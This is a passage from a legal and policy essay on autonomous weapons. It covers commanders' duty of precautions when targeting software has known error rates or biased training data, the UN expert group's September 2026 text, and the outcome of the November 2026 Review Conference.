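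The commander who knew of the 10 per cent error rate could have looked for a time with less civilian traffic. If only five civilian trucks use the road at night, the expected number of wrongful attacks falls from five to 0.5. The duty probably requires him to wait unless the army trucks would escape. It may also require him to use piloted drones if he has them and they would spare more civilians.

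The commander whose weapon had never been tested in this terrain would probably breach the duty unless the attack was urgent, because he had obvious ways to learn more, such as testing it on reconnaissance footage of the road. Whether the commander who knew neither fact breached the duty depends largely on whether the information was reasonably available. If it was in a file he could have requested, the state will find it hard to argue that he did everything feasible.

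Article 57 does not mention training data, and lawyers have only begun to work out how it applies to such data. Bruun and Bo argue that correcting bias may be a legal obligation as well as good practice. Their main reason is that armies must take constant care to spare civilians, which arguably means all civilians, including people whose age, disability or way of life makes them look unusual to the software. They want developers to consider where the weapon is meant to be used when they collect and label data, and to employ diverse teams for this work. They also mention the rule against adverse distinction, which forbids discrimination by race, religion or sex, but concede that it may protect only people in an army's custody and not apply to targeting.

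People who use a decision-support system can add further checks before each attack. Nobody may be able to check an autonomous weapon's output after launch, so Bruun and Bo conclude that users must exercise their judgement beforehand. They would restrict such weapons to situations where bias is unlikely to cause harm, such as attacks on clearly identifiable military objects in places without civilians. This is stricter than most armies would accept, but it follows fairly directly from the duty to verify, because a commander who cannot verify each target has to choose a place where almost anything the weapon finds will be military.

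Bo adds in her reply to Heller that developers must train and test a recogniser on people and objects that are not targets, as well as on targets. She cites a report on the 2021 war in Gaza as evidence that armies do not always do this. A dataset of military trucks with no water trucks would fail her requirement, whoever the drivers were.

The duty is less useful against faults that arise long before an attack, because it binds people who plan or decide on attacks, not someone who labelled pictures two years earlier. For such faults, the main legal safeguard is the state's duty to review new weapons.

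### The text of 4 September 2026

The Group of Governmental Experts adopted its final report by consensus after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. The last session was closed to observers and ran until three the next morning, according to *10년 끌다 30시간 벼락치기... AI 살상무기 문턱 낮아졌다*, a Korean-language account in OhmyNews by a campaigner who was in Geneva. The report contains elements for a possible instrument but is not itself binding. States removed several safeguards during the negotiations, and UNODA, the United Nations disarmament office, lists the drafts of 7 July and 3 September separately from the final version.

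States argued at length about the definition of an autonomous weapon. In August the ICRC (2026) had called the July draft's definition workable and urged states not to narrow it. One dispute was over whether the definition should exclude weapons when a human has selected "the specific group of targets" or "a group of specific targets". OhmyNews reports that Pakistan, Brazil, Austria, Norway, Bangladesh and the ICRC wanted the second wording. Pakistan feared that an army could call everyone who matched a data profile, such as people carrying weapons, a "specific group" and then claim that its weapon was not autonomous. The first wording prevailed. The chair explained that choosing a class of target is not enough, which should prevent the reading Pakistan feared, but an explanation given in a meeting carries less weight than the text.

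#### Human judgement and control

The text requires control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law of armed conflict, according to a summary that the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, gave diplomats a few days later. His summary appears in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting. The Italian delegate added that people may exercise this control directly or indirectly. The text does not seem to require a person to approve each attack.

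Earlier drafts had put "human judgement" before "control". The United States wanted the order reversed, with support from Britain, Israel, Japan and South Korea. Egypt objected that with "control" first, an army could claim to comply by fitting a safety device. Egypt's side lost, but Ireland and Norway won an extra sentence, quoted by OhmyNews. Whatever form their control takes, people "need to exercise judgement to determine those measures necessary" for compliance, and must put those measures into practice. This is better protection than keeping "judgement" first would have been, because a commander who simply accepted the manufacturer's settings would have trouble showing that he had judged which measures the attack required.

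#### Limits on use

States also agreed on restrictions for weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law, and on measures for exercising control. The chair's summary does not list the control measures. In its 2023 report, the same group recommended that states, when necessary, limit a weapon's targets and the duration, area and scale of its use. On 3 September 2026, the chair told delegates that part of the new list of measures was essentially the language of that report, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), another automatic transcript. The adopted measures therefore probably include limits of this kind.

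The chair had also deleted a paragraph that, according to Austria, dealt with manufacturing among other matters. Some states would not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, and he thought "should" might weaken existing duties. Most data faults arise during design and development, and Human Rights Watch reports that the final text does not refer to either stage.

#### Testing, bias and accountability

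The text contains measures to reduce risk at several stages of a weapon's life. They depend on a requirement that people can understand how the weapon will be used and what effects to expect in different circumstances. The chair had softened this requirement on 3 September, reasoning that an army can make a weapon understandable but can hardly ensure that anyone understands it. A test report that is easy to understand but false could satisfy the softer version.

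France listed subjects that the group had discussed but left out of the text, including the technical details of testing and the legal review of modified weapons. The United States also wanted more time to settle when a modification requires a new review. As a result, the text provides little guidance for an army that updates its recogniser during a war. It also omits a safeguard, included in earlier drafts, against weapons that significantly change their own mission parameters.

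On 3 September, Armenia welcomed the draft's safeguards on reliability and bias. Human Rights Watch lists reliability, predictability, explainability and traceability among the references that states later removed. Neither this list nor the chair's summary mentions bias, so it is unclear from them whether states kept that safeguard.

The text also has provisions on responsibility and accountability. Stop Killer Robots' *Box V* (2026), a statement by a coalition of campaign groups, welcomed a sentence in the March draft under which nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. Armenia's remarks show that the draft of 3 September still included a human chain of command and control. According to France, the text does not explain how to put accountability into practice. A rule against transferring responsibility to machines does not establish which person is responsible for a fault that everyone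 missed.

#### Which views the rules reflect

The existing law and the new text draw on all four views of responsibility.

| Rule or provision | View it is closest to | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake of fact | No one is fairly to blame | An honest mistake can remove guilt |
| Recklessness, where courts accept it | Limits set before launch | The commander answers for a risk he knowingly accepted |
| Command responsibility | Shared responsibility | Superiors answer for failing to prevent or punish others' crimes |
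| Duty of precautions | Limits set before launch | Planners must choose the weapon, place and time with care |
| Human judgement about necessary measures | Limits set before launch | People can exercise it before the attack |
| Measures across the weapon's life | Shared responsibility | Developers, testers and users all have work to do |
| No transfer of responsibility to machines | None in particular | It excludes the machine without choosing among the people |
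| State responsibility under existing law | Answering without control | The state can owe reparation even if no individual is guilty |

The new text probably fits the second view best. It requires much of the people who use a weapon and, after the deletions, less of those who build it. This works better for faults that a commander can guard against, such as a change in traffic, than for faults that only the engineers could find.

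### The Review Conference of November 2026

The convention's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 and ended early on 21 November. Before it began, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. The convention works by consensus, so any member can block a decision, and the proposal failed.

States gave the expert group a new mandate for 2027 and 2028. A News reports that the group will develop an instrument on how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, and recommend in 2028 whether it should be binding. The conference's president said in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* that some delegations had refused to accept the word "negotiate". The agreed word was "elaborate", according to the Associated Press in WFTV's *Nations agree to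 extend talks on AI killer robots*.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the United Nations disarmament chief, called the mandate a significant achievement, because a binding agreement remains possible. The Secretary-General had wanted one by the end of 2026. The ICRC, quoted in A News, regretted a missed opportunity.

Supporters of binding rules were in the majority. Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 states in favour of a treaty, and Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, reported about 100. In October, 163 states had backed a United Nations resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument, though not all of them necessarily wanted it to be binding.

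Austria mainly argues that without common rules, each state will interpret the law for itself. The disputes over recklessness and honest mistakes show that this is already happening. The ICRC worries about weapons whose effects nobody can predict. Human Rights Watch (2026), in a joint appeal with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, warned that armies were adopting autonomous weapons while diplomatic talks continued, and that accountability for violations could erode.

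The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal, according to Reuters. Russia had explained at the preparatory meeting in September that it considers existing humanitarian law sufficient, expects autonomous weapons to reduce harm, and wants each state to decide how to exercise human control. The United States asked there for several more years of work on how existing rules apply, with states voluntarily describing their own practice, but did not reject an instrument. India, which also wanted more discussion, warned against stigmatising new technology and pointed out that states face different threats.

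Russia is right that the law already covers these weapons, but the law is still unclear. States could agree that humanitarian law applies in full and still disagree about whether an honest mistake caused by wrong labels breaches it. The American request for more detail is more reasonable, since a treaty drafted now might repeat the gaps in the September text. But while states wait, armies will go on fielding weapons for at least two years without common rules on testing or modification.

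A binding instrument would not necessarily make anyone criminally liable for machine errors. The convention's 1996 amended protocol on landmines requires states to punish people who "wilfully" kill or seriously injure civilians in violation of its rules. If a protocol on autonomous weapons copied that clause, courts would still have to decide whether a commander who knew of a 10 per cent error rate had acted wilfully. To settle the matter, states would have to say in the protocol that accepting an unjustified risk is enough.
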